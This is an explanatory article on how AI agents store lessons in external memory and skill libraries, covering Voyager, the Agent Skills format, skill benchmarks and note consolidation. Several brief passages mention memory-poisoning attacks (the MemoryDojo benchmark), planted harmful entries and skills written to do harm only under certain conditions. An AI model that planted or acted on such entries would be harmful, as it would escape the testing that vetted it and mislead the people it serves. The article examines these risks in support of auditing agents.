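# External memory and skill libraries as inspectable stores of what AI agents learn

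## Where an AI agent can keep what it learns

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps. At each step it can do something such as search a database, edit a file or send a message, then look at the result and choose what to do next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight". Much of this work produces lessons that are useful for later tasks, such as which approach failed or what a company's refund policy allows. External memory and skill libraries store these lessons outside the model, as notes, searchable records or reusable code.

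### Weights, context and harness

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output for a given input depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. Developers set the weights by training the network, first running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights when its predictions are wrong. Later they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. At any point they can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A vetted checkpoint is one that has passed safety and performance tests.

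The context is the text the model receives in one call. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines it as the set of tokens that go into the model when it generates an output. It includes the standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents or tool results that the software has added. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maximum length has grown from about 2,000 tokens to more than 100,000, but that models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long input, so a person or program still has to choose what goes in.

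The harness, which many authors call a "scaffold", is the software around the model that supplies its tools, its memory and the text it sees. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, separates the model with its weights θ from everything that isn't weights, such as the code that passes the model's requests to tools and the code that picks the final answer out of its reply. The harness can matter a great deal. Zhou and colleagues describe a coding agent that has to add a feature to a large project, run the tests and submit the change. Without help, the model has to hold the project's layout, its conventions and the state of the work in one fragile prompt. A harness can supply all of this from files when the model needs it, which makes the problem easier without changing the weights.

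### Why a model with fixed weights starts over

Most deployed agents run on weights that stay fixed while they work, so the model's next output depends only on those weights, the context and random sampling. When a task ends, the harness clears the context, and nothing from the task remains to affect later outputs. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that builds its own skill library, calls this condition "stateless". In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same type of crash a hundred times but approaches the next one as if it were new.

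Within a task, however, an error message at step three can change what the agent does at step four, because the message is still in the context. When the context is gone, the agent loses the lesson unless it has been stored elsewhere.

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a review that compares memory in brains and in agents, lists three places where an agent can keep what it learns: the weights, the context window and an external store.

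To put a lesson into the weights, developers fine-tune the model on records of the task. The model can then apply the lesson without looking anything up, and Zhou and colleagues count speed and broad generalisation among the strengths of knowledge stored this way. But updating the weights is demanding. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the training infrastructure, the risk of catastrophic forgetting (new training damages old abilities) and a fresh round of evaluation and safety testing for every update. Even one changed fact, such as who heads a government, may call for retraining or for targeted editing that risks side effects elsewhere. Knowledge in the weights is also hard to audit, because it is spread across billions of numbers. Updates complicate oversight further, because earlier test results are evidence about the model as it was before the update.

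An agent can keep a lesson in its context only if the context is never cleared. This can work for one long job, until the text reaches the length limit or becomes so cluttered that the model uses it badly.

An external store is any record outside the weights that persists between tasks and that the harness later puts into the context or executes. According to *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026), the main advantage is that people can inspect the store, edit it and move it to another agent, because it sits outside the model. A stored note affects the model only when the harness puts it back into the context, so even if the store holds a million entries, the model can use only the few that fit.

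### The agent as a pair

We can write an agent as a pair (θ, M), where θ is its weights and M is its external store. Our example is an agent that handles returns for an online shop. The setting and the seven-day rule for express replacement that appears below come from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), which uses them to explain kinds of memory. The customers, their orders and the supervisor are fictitious. The external store starts empty, so M_0 = ∅.

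The first request, x_1, comes from a customer whose lamp arrived cracked four days ago. The agent looks up the order and books an ordinary replacement. The customer objects to the ten-day wait, and a supervisor steps in: damaged goods qualify for express replacement if the customer reports them within seven days. The record of the task, τ_1, contains the request, each tool call with its result, the replies and the supervisor's correction. An update procedure U now turns the old store and this record into a new store:

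M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)

In practice, U is often another call to a language model, with instructions to extract a lesson. Here it writes the only entry in M_1: "When an item arrived damaged and the customer reports it within seven days, order an express replacement."

The next day a second customer reports a chipped mug. This is x_2. Before the agent starts work, a retrieval procedure ρ searches the store for entries that bear on the request:

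c = ρ(M_{t-1}, x)

Given M_1 and x_2, ρ returns the express-replacement rule, and the harness places it before the customer's message. The agent's weights θ are the same as yesterday, but it books the faster delivery because its input has changed. The subscripts show the order of events. The agent reads the store as the previous task left it and writes to it only after the current task ends, so the supervisor's correction came too late to help with the lamp.

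The two equations come from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory. They don't specify how U and ρ work. U may extract facts, link related entries or merge them. ρ may return the few entries most similar to the request, or run a more elaborate search. Yang and colleagues retrieve entries once, before each session, whereas the agent that Tablan and colleagues built can search the store at any time during a conversation.

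*Memento-Skills* has a formula for how a changing store changes behaviour while the model stays fixed. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the agent takes action a on request x is

P(a | x, M) = Σ μ(c | x, M) · p_θ(a | x, c)

where the sum runs over the entries c in the store, μ is the probability that retrieval picks entry c, and p_θ is the probability that the fixed model takes action a once it has c in its context. Suppose the shop's store holds the express-replacement rule and an irrelevant note about gift wrapping. With the rule in its context the model orders express delivery 95 per cent of the time, and with the gift-wrapping note 10 per cent. If retrieval finds the rule in 80 per cent of cases, the agent gets it right with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. A clearer rule would raise the 0.95 and a better search would raise the 0.8, and neither needs any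 change to θ.

Tablan and colleagues measured how much saved lessons help an agent on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent talks with a simulated customer and has to leave a database in the correct final state. Every version of the agent could search about 700 policy documents and went through all the tasks four times. The baseline agent kept nothing between passes. A second version was told only whether it had succeeded and wrote lessons from that. Its success rate was 1.6 times the baseline. A third version also saw the verified sequence of actions after each failure. Its success rate was 2.6 times the baseline, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. Those figures are for Mistral Large. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, these corrections raised the success rate from 0.248 to 0.397.

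The authors work for a company that develops the memory system being tested. A bigger limitation is probably that the agent was given the same tasks again, and in the third version it had already seen the right answer. The experiment is good evidence that stored text can change what a fixed model does, but much weaker evidence that lessons carry over to new tasks.

### Events, facts and procedures

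The kinds of entry in M are usually named after terms from the psychology of human memory. Episodic memory holds events, such as a customer with a cracked lamp refusing an ordinary replacement on Tuesday. Semantic memory holds facts that are no longer tied to one occasion, such as the seven-day limit. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as the steps for checking a delivery date and creating an express order. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) treats this division as a useful idealisation, and real entries can fit more than one kind. The shop's when-then rule, for example, is both a fact about policy and a small procedure. Zhou and colleagues put information about particular users in a separate group because it needs its own rules for privacy and retention.

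An entry can also change kind. After hundreds of similar returns, a model might replace the separate records with one general rule. This is consolidation, the rewriting, merging or deleting of entries, usually by a model working between tasks. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent has to decide what is worth keeping before it knows what work comes next, and describes a process called "dreaming" that helps the company's model Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* cautions that moving from events to general rules usually depends on rules that developers write by hand or on a model's summaries, both of which are fragile and hard to validate.

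A skill is a reusable procedure stored as code, written instructions, or both. Jiang and colleagues define it by four parts. The applicability condition is a yes-or-no test of whether the skill fits what the agent observes and its current goal. The executable policy maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to another skill. The termination condition determines when the skill has finished, successfully or not. The interface has a name, parameters and a return value, and lets the agent or another program call the skill.

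The shop's agent might have a skill for damaged goods that applies when a customer reports damage and ends when an express order exists or the claim has failed. The skill calls tools. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as looking up an order, and involves no decisions. A plan is the agent's breakdown of one customer's problem into steps. It normally lasts only for that session, and the agent still has to interpret it before acting. A stored event, such as the record of Tuesday's cracked lamp, can inform a decision, but the agent can't run it. These differences affect how people check an entry. Jiang and colleagues list relevance and recency as the things to verify for a stored event, and the correctness and safety of outcomes for a skill.

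A skill library is a searchable collection of skills that the agent can add to. In a well-known early example, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves its working programs. Researchers disagree on whether skills count as memory. Jiang and colleagues call them a form of procedural memory, while Zhou and colleagues say that a pattern stops being memory once the harness turns it into explicit, reusable guidance. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since the skill is stored in M and outside θ on either view.

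### One approved model, many experienced copies

Splitting the agent into θ and M suggests a way for agents to gain experience without making their safety tests obsolete. A developer tests one model and approves a checkpoint, θ*. Many copies of θ* then go to work and record what they learn in external stores, which they may share. A copy that has never handled a cracked lamp could then use a lesson recorded by another copy. In the store that Tablan and colleagues built, an entry from one agent already becomes available to every other agent connected to the same memory, even if the agents serve different users or run on different models.

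At time t, each copy of an agent is the pair (θ*, M_t), where the weights θ* stay fixed and the store M_t grows. If someone fine-tunes a copy, the operator can reset its weights to θ* and keep the store. People can open M_t, read what the agents have learned, and correct or delete bad rules.

Testers try the model in a limited range of contexts, and the store is meant to change those contexts, so the approval of θ* covers less than it may seem to. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) make a related argument about coding agents in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. They also describe the agent as a pair, with frozen weights W and a changeable scaffold C, which is broader than M because it includes tools, tests and prompts. They compare the agent to a craftsman who can do more with better tools but doesn't become more dexterous. For example, an agent might write a script that runs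 tests in isolation, reuse it in later rounds, and so produce repairs that it previously had no way to check. They conclude that frozen weights guarantee that performance eventually reaches a ceiling, but not that behaviour stays steady until then, and that auditors should track changes to the scaffold too.

Their argument rests on two explicit assumptions, that rewriting the scaffold can widen the agent's reach and that the weights set a final limit. They have designed an experiment that would settle the question but have not run it. External stores require only the weaker premise that the same weights behave differently with a different store, which the τ-bench results already support. Approving θ* therefore does not mean approving (θ*, M_t) for every M_t that the copies may later write. The arrangement may fail because ordinary use makes the store drift from what anyone intended, because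 an outsider plants a harmful entry, or because stored text comes to carry goals and dispositions that the vetted checkpoint did not show in its tests.

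## Skill libraries written as code

Some external stores hold programs as well as notes. A program is in one way easier to check than a note, because the harness can run it and record what happens. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) built a Minecraft agent around this idea. Minecraft is a computer game in which players gather materials, craft tools and explore a very large world. It has no set goal, but its tools progress from wood through stone and iron to diamond, and each level helps the player reach the next. The agent runs on GPT-4, which the researchers could use only through OpenAI's API, so whatever the agent learned had to go into its context or its library.

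### How Voyager learns a skill

Each cycle starts with what Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum, a call to GPT-4 that proposes a task. The prompt lists the agent's inventory, surroundings, and completed and failed tasks, with instructions to propose something new that isn't too hard yet. GPT-4 replies with a short phrase such as "Craft 1 furnace". The prompt rules out building and planting because the agent receives no images of the game, and text alone would not confirm the result. The library therefore holds mostly skills whose effects show up in text, usually as items in the inventory.

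GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its context includes the game's basic commands, up to five skills from the library, and an instruction to keep the function general, since later functions will reuse it. The harness runs the function in the game and collects feedback from the game, such as a message that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots, and errors from the program interpreter. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and after the error it wrote a program for a wooden axe.

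A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the program has done the task. It receives the task and the agent's state after the run, and returns either yes or no with advice. GPT-4 uses the advice, messages and errors to rewrite the program. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

If the answer is yes, the harness saves the program. The smaller model GPT-3.5 describes it in at most six sentences, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to those of texts with similar meanings. For the next task, GPT-3.5 writes a rough suggestion for solving it. The harness embeds this suggestion together with feedback from the game and fetches the five programs whose descriptions have the closest vectors. In a test of 309 retrievals, the top five included the right skill 96.5 per cent of the time.

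In simplified pseudocode:

```
library = empty
repeat:
    task = propose_task(state, completed, failed)
    code = none; feedback = none
    for round = 1 to 4:
        skills = five nearest programs to (task, feedback)
        code = write_program(task, skills, code, feedback, state)
        state, messages, errors = run(code)
        success, advice = judge(task, state)
        feedback = (messages, errors, advice)
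        if success: leave the inner loop
    if success:
        library.add(key = embed(describe(code)), value = code)
        completed.add(task)
    else:
        failed.add(task)
```

A program in the library can call earlier ones. The skill for mining cobblestone, for instance, calls a skill for crafting a wooden pickaxe if the agent doesn't have one. The skill for making planks calls a skill for mining logs. In outline it looks like this:

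```
craftWoodenPlanks():
    log = first kind of log in the inventory
    if log is empty:
        mineWoodLog()          # an earlier skill
    plank = the kind of plank that matches log
    craft(plank)
```

GPT-4 doesn't have to work out again how to find a tree and cut it down, because one line calls the skill that already does it. A later skill that needs planks can call the plank-making skill in the same way.

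### What the library added

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three other ways of running GPT-4 as an agent. ReAct alternates reasoning with action, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT breaks a goal into smaller goals. They counted prompting iterations, the rounds in which an agent asks the model for code. In 160 iterations Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. It made its first wooden tool after 6 iterations on average, 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, which took 92. It reached stone tools 8.5 times faster and iron tools 6.4 times faster. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of three runs.

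These figures describe the whole system, and the library accounts for very little of the largest one. Without its library, Voyager still made a wooden tool after 7 iterations, and it reached stone tools slightly sooner than the full version (9 iterations instead of 11). This is as expected, since the library is almost empty at the start. Later, the version without a library took 29 iterations to reach iron tools instead of 21, never reached diamond, and levelled off in its discovery of new items.

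Other parts of the system also mattered a great deal. Removing the call that judges success cut the number of items by 73 per cent, and replacing the curriculum with tasks in random order cut it by 93 per cent. The comparison with other agents is a little unfair, because those agents were designed for text tasks and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft.

A better test of the library is whether it helps elsewhere. The researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not done before, with a limit of 50 iterations. The table gives the average number of iterations, with the number of successful runs out of three in brackets.

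| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager with library | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |
| Voyager without library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | none (0) | 30 (2) |
| AutoGPT alone | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) |

With the library, Voyager needed 22 to 47 per cent fewer iterations. AutoGPT's successes rose from none to four in twelve runs, so the programs were of some use to an agent that had not written them. But both agents used GPT-4 and played the same game with the same basic commands. The experiment therefore shows that skills can transfer to a new map, but not whether they still work with a different model or different rules.

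### From functions to packages

Many skill libraries now hold packages instead of single functions. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, a skill is a folder. It must contain a file named SKILL.md, which has a name and a short description at the top and instructions below. It can also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. At the start of a task, the agent has only the names and descriptions in its context. If a skill seems to fit, the agent reads its instructions, and opens or runs the other files if it needs them. Developers call this progressive disclosure, and it keeps a large library from filling the context.

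The shop's agent from the previous section could keep its procedure for damaged goods in such a folder. SKILL.md would contain instructions on when to offer an express replacement and what to ask the customer, and a script would check whether the customer reported the damage within seven days.

Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in October 2026, as Chalef, Evans and colleagues recount in *Learning by Doing* (2026). Coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI can load it. In *SkillsBench* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues counted about two million skills in public sources, up from 37,000 in January 2026. They removed duplicates only within each source, so the number of distinct skills is probably lower. The median instruction file is roughly 1,200 tokens long.

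A package is less predictable than a function. The computer runs Voyager's stored programs as written, but a model has to interpret the instructions in SKILL.md and may follow them loosely or not at all. However, a package can cover work that is hard to write as code. Developers can also train a skill into the model's weights, but it then loses the advantages of an external store.

Libraries of code have also spread to robots. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts robots that act directly from frozen weights with robots that write their own programs. Very few of the second kind combine a library that grows between tasks, feedback from execution, and a search over competing programs. Its examples of those that do, ASPIRE, ENPIRE and RoboClaw, all date from 2026. The robot skills sold in commercial marketplaces are much simpler. They play back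 a fixed motion and can't, for example, adjust a robot's grip to a softer fruit.

### The life of a skill

Jiang and colleagues divide the life of a skill into seven stages. Someone, or the agent itself, notices a recurring task (discovery) and tries ways of doing it (practice). A model or a person extracts a general procedure (distillation) and saves it (storage). Later the agent finds the skill and may combine it with others (retrieval and composition), then runs it (execution). In the last stage, people or software revise or retire a skill that no longer works (evaluation and update). Voyager covers most of these stages, but its published loop has no step that retests programs already in the library.

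Maintenance becomes harder as a library grows, partly because skills overlap. *SkillZip* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two skills, one for cleaning spreadsheet files and one for making pivot tables, that both begin by reading the columns, tidying the headers and counting the rows. An agent that needs only these steps may load both packages in full. Using a model to shorten the skills can remove a precondition or a check, even if the result reads much like the original. SkillZip therefore splits skills into sections and records which inputs and checks each operation depends on. It stores repeated sequences once, with a link to the full source, and splits or retires a shared sequence that causes failures. It shrank the library by a factor of 3.46 and preserved 99.2 per cent of the dependencies.

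Chalef and colleagues describe a service that covers the whole cycle and is sold by Zep, their employer. The agent's harness records each attempt at a task, along with its outcome and the strength of the evidence for that outcome. A result from a test suite or an authorised person counts as strong evidence, while the agent's own report of success counts as weak. Only strongly verified successes can support a new skill. One model call drafts the skill and cites a recorded event for each claim, and another checks the claims against the events. Ordinary code confirms that the cited events exist, and scanners look for private data and for instructions that came from a tool's output. By default, no person has to approve the skill. Each accepted change creates a new version, so a reviewer can restore an earlier one.

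After that, a skill's record affects how high it ranks in searches. Suppose n separate tasks support a skill, and agents have since used it in t tasks with verified outcomes, s of them successful. Its search weight is

w = (k · n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

where k sets how much the original evidence counts. Take k = 4 and a skill that the shop's agent learned from one return. It starts at w = (4 × 0.5)/4 = 0.5. Three verified failures would lower it to 2/7, or about 0.29, and six successes with no failures would raise it to 8/10.

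To test the service, Chalef and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt tasks, compiled skills from its successes, and gave the skills to three weaker models. They used three benchmarks (banking support, programming against simulated apps, and office operations) and several levels of reasoning effort. The skills helped in all 26 combinations, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

However, the weaker models were repeating tasks that the stronger one had already done, and the agent in the experiment by Tablan and colleagues also met the same tasks again. On the banking benchmark, the gain was 17.0 points for tasks that Opus had solved every time and 0.6 points for tasks it had never solved. Some of these skills contain the names of tools that an agent would otherwise have to look up, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the names and how much from the procedures. On the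 app benchmark, there was mostly almost no gain for tasks that differed only in their details from the task a skill was based on.

The best evidence for transfer comes from a smaller experiment with ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Skills from training games raised a small model's success rate from 74.6 to 82.8 per cent in rooms it had not seen, even though its prompt already contained a solved example of the same type of chore. All six types of chore had also appeared in the training games.

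### Whether skills help

SkillsBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests skills that people wrote. It has 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted each task three times with skills and three times without, and a program checked the results. Contributors had to supply general expertise rather than the solution to a task, and the organisers screened the skills for leaked answers. The average pass rate rose from 33.9 per cent without skills to 50.5 per cent with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

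Gains varied widely around the average. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and operations research, probably because the models already had better methods there. Results got worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases that Li and colleagues examined, a skill had replaced a good simple method with a heavy one, or had led the agent to use a solver that it couldn't debug. Skills of compact or standard length added about 20 points, while the most exhaustive ones added 0.7.

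Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate instead. Li and colleagues had an agent read a task and write skills for it without solving it, then had a fresh session attempt the task with those skills. Compared with using no skills, the pass rate fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Bad advice was only one of the causes. In 10 of 12 audited runs with two of the harnesses, the agent never opened the new skills. In the third harness, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that the task needed. But some skills did contain confident errors. One asserted that a 3D scan used millimetres and supplied a script with a thousandfold conversion. The solving agent ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept the millimetre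 reading as well, so this failure is less clear-cut than it looked.)

The agents in this experiment wrote down a procedure before anyone had tried it, so the result doesn't show that agents can't write useful skills. Voyager saves a program after a successful run, and Chalef and colleagues compile skills from verified successes. The comparison suggests that a successful attempt matters more than whether a human or a model writes the skill, although no experiment here has tested the two factors separately.

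The scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains that later releases replaced some tasks and changed the instructions or skills of others, so scores from papers that used different releases aren't directly comparable.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that skills gave almost no average benefit in software engineering. The researchers paired each of 98 public skills with a real software project and had a model write ten requirements that each skill ought to help with, along with tests for each requirement. Four combinations of model and harness worked on every requirement with and without the skill, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. The share of tests passed was 76.6 per cent without skills and 76.9 per cent with them.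 By the researchers' statistical test, four skills helped, two did harm and 92 had no detectable effect.

Even some of those six labels may be due to chance. If none of the 98 skills had any effect, a test at the 5 per cent level would still flag up to about five of them. Two of the effects are large and appear in all four combinations, so they are probably real. A skill for a configuration library called Viper raised performance by 17.7 points. The agent used the library in all 40 runs with the skill but in only 20 without it, and tended to write a fragile substitute in the rest. A skill for asynchronous programming in Python lowered performance by 17.0 points. With only ten requirements per skill, the test could also have missed many smaller effects in either direction.

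One of the failures shows that relevant advice can make an agent perform worse. The task was to add four workflow files to the `ci/` folder. The skill contained a template for this kind of file, but the template used a different folder. The agent followed the task and passed all 16 checks when it worked without the skill, but with the skill it used the template's folder and failed 14 of them.

The two benchmarks' results differ so much partly because their makers chose tasks differently. Li and colleagues rejected tasks that an agent could solve without guidance, and tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Their 16.6-point gain is therefore an average over tasks that were likely to benefit from skills. Han and colleagues started from skills that people can already install, and their agents passed three quarters of the tests without help. Software engineering also had one of the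 smallest gains of any field in SkillsBench.

A skill seems to help when it supplies a procedure that the agent would otherwise have left out. Whether it does so depends on the agent as much as on the skill. When Han and colleagues ran the same model in two harnesses, 40 of the 98 skills changed from helping to hurting or the reverse, though many of these effects were small enough to be noise. A skill that helps one model may add nothing to a newer one that already follows the procedure unprompted.

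Agents also have to find the right skill. Li and colleagues concluded that this was usually not the bottleneck, but their agents had only a few skills to choose from in each task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes a harder test on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Performance was best when the researchers told the agent to load the right skills. It dropped when the agent had to decide for itself, and again when the researchers mixed in irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000.

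### What a successful run proves

Voyager admits a program to its library after one success. Let p be the program, s₀ the state of the game when it started and J the judge. A successful run establishes that

J(p(s₀)) = success

Reuse depends on a much stronger claim, that p gives an acceptable result from every state in which the agent may later call it.

The plank skill above shows the gap, because it works only if the agent already has a log. If the inventory contains no log, the variable `log` is empty. The program then mines a log but never updates the variable, so it finds no matching plank and tries to craft an item with no name. The learning loop may hide the fault, because a failed first run leaves a log in the inventory and the same program could then pass in the next round. Any later skill that calls this one has the same fault.

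The judge can also be wrong. In one example in its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie, but an agent that already had some would pass too. Wang and colleagues report the opposite error, in which the judge did not count spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

In Minecraft these mistakes waste a few iterations. Suppose instead that the shop's agent writes a script for damaged goods and tests it on the cracked lamp, which the customer reported after four days. The script passes even if it doesn't check the seven-day limit. If the test looks only for an express order, the script also passes when it issues a refund on top of the replacement. The test shows that the script can produce the right order for this customer, but not what it does when a customer reports the damage after three weeks.

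Chalef and colleagues decided not to run candidate skills, because they would need a safe copy of every customer's systems and access to its tools. They rely instead on the verified success of the original attempt. But a model then rewrites that attempt as a general procedure, which may enter the library before anyone has run it, unless the customer requires its own evaluation. The procedure's first failure can therefore happen in live use, after which its search weight falls.

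A better admission test would run a skill from several starting states, including some where it should stop without acting, and check for unwanted changes as well as the intended one. Han and colleagues' results imply that the test should also use the same model and harness as the deployed agent. Such a test would have caught the fault in the plank skill and the missing seven-day limit. It could still miss a security hole that no test case touches, or a published skill written to do harm only under certain conditions.

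## Notes and retrieval stores

Many lessons are hard to turn into a program. The shop's agent might learn that people who ordered a gift care more about the delivery date than about a refund. A note can hold this in one sentence, though the harness can't test it by running it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent for puzzle games that at first kept its rules as prose and had no way to check them against the record of earlier moves. A later version wrote its rules as scripts that it could run against the record, and a mismatch showed that a rule needed revision. The usefulness of notes depends more on what the model writes down and whether it finds the note again.

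### What the agent writes down

After the task with the cracked lamp, the harness can save the full record, or transcript, but the rule about express replacement is only one line among hundreds. The agent itself usually picks out such a line and writes it in a note, either during the task or just after it.

Anthropic studied how well its Claude models make this choice. In one test, from the benchmark Continual Learning Bench, a model answered a series of questions by querying a database. After answering each question, it saw the correct answer and could write notes in a folder. Every question began in a new session, so only the folder carried over.

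A Chinese account of the study, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), describes how the notes changed from one model to the next. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about what had gone wrong. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to form a guess after a wrong answer, test it and store the result as a rule, usually with a reason for believing it. A Korean summary by 박 (2026), *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, reports that notes raised the average score of Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and that of Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833.

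A guess can do harm because an agent that reads the note in a later session can't tell it was a guess. If the shop's agent had written "Unhappy customers get express replacements", it might later order express delivery for a lamp that broke after a month. 박 reports that untested guesses and outdated notes interfered with later tasks. Part of the trouble with Sonnet 4.6 was that it read its notes first less than half the time. An extra instruction to read the notes and explicitly test its guesses raised its score from 0.364 to 0.641 (Lorica, 2026, *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*). Since the instruction asked for both, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the testing.

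Narrow rules about what to record made notes less useful to stronger models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of having notes when the researchers told them to record only failures.

Anthropic also had models play Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which badges mark the player's progress. Each model had a folder it could read and change. According to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files totaling about 978,000 characters and won one badge after about 10,000 steps. At the same point, the newer Claude Fable 5 had 10 files totaling about 43,400 characters and had won four badges.

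Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it met in the game. The files kept going out of date as the game moved on, and the agent spent more and more of its effort searching them. At around step 10,000 it started a fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game. Fable 5 left out of its notes whatever the screen shows on every turn, such as its money and position. It kept plans, routes and rules that it would otherwise have had to work out again.

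The two models differ in far more than their notes. Fable 5 would probably play better with any kind of memory, so the comparison can't show that fewer files lead to more badges. The 17 steps spent on tidying are better evidence that a large store can hinder an agent.

Fable 5's own rules could also rest on weak evidence. It threw seven balls at one of the easiest creatures to catch and failed each time. Then it changed the timing of its button presses, caught the creature, and saved the new timing as a rule. The game decides catches partly at random, so the eighth ball might have worked without the change.

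### Going back over the notes

A wrong note stays wrong until someone compares it with what happened. A model can do this during consolidation, when it can read notes and transcripts side by side while no customer is waiting. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes its version, called dreaming, as a scheduled review of past sessions and memory stores that extracts patterns and curates the notes. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* adds that one run reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new store. The old store stays intact, so an operator can go back to it.

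In the shop, several copies of the agent might each have recorded the express-replacement rule in slightly different words, and one might have written ten days instead of seven. A dreaming run would find the supervisor's message in the transcript, correct the number and merge the duplicates into one note. According to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), dreaming can also link notes into a wiki, move valuable ones to where every session will load them, organise them around a particular goal, and fill gaps that earlier sessions left.

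In one such case, from the Pokémon experiment, the player has to cross a mountain from west to east through a cave to make progress. A ledge near the western entrance drops the player back onto the road, and the player can't climb back up. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark and wrongly noted that the building stood on the eastern side. It therefore treated the mountain as already crossed and walked off the ledge.

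The researchers ran dreaming on the folder containing this mistake. The process compared the notes with the transcript, found the error and rewrote the note. The agent then crossed the mountain and reached the next city, whereas with the wrong note it had fallen off the ledge three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached the city. The test covered a single error that the researchers already knew about. The correction was also possible only because the transcript contained better information than the note. If a customer had lied about a delivery date, for example, the transcript would contain the same false date.

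Consolidation can also do damage, because repeated summarising can distort the notes that remain. The puzzle-game agent with prose memory compressed 2,416 entries into 106. But an agent that never revises its notes may be worse off than one with no notes. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that could only add notes scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent without memory.

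### Transcripts, notes, wikis and preloaded text

Anthropic separates four forms that the same lesson can take. An agent may use all of them at once.

| Form | What it holds | How it reaches the context | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Everything that happened in a task | The agent searches it or rereads it | The useful line is hard to find |
| Note | What the agent judged important | The agent opens the file, or the harness retrieves it | The agent may have misjudged or misunderstood |
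| Wiki | Pages on one topic each, with links | The agent follows links from page to page | Models have to build and maintain it |
| Preloaded text | A few facts, and pointers to other files | The harness adds it to every session | A mistake reaches every session |

An agent can use preloaded text without knowing there is anything to look for. However, the text takes up space in every context, and models follow long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which acts as an index to the others. The shop could preload one line, "Damaged goods: see returns.md", and keep the details in that file.

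To test wikis, Anthropic used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. The researchers asked 25 questions and scored the answers by the share of marking criteria they met. Answers based on the wiki alone scored 13 per cent after two sessions and 48 per cent after all 128. Answers based on searching the original files scored 53 per cent without the wiki and 61 per cent with it. The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question, 机器之心 reports.

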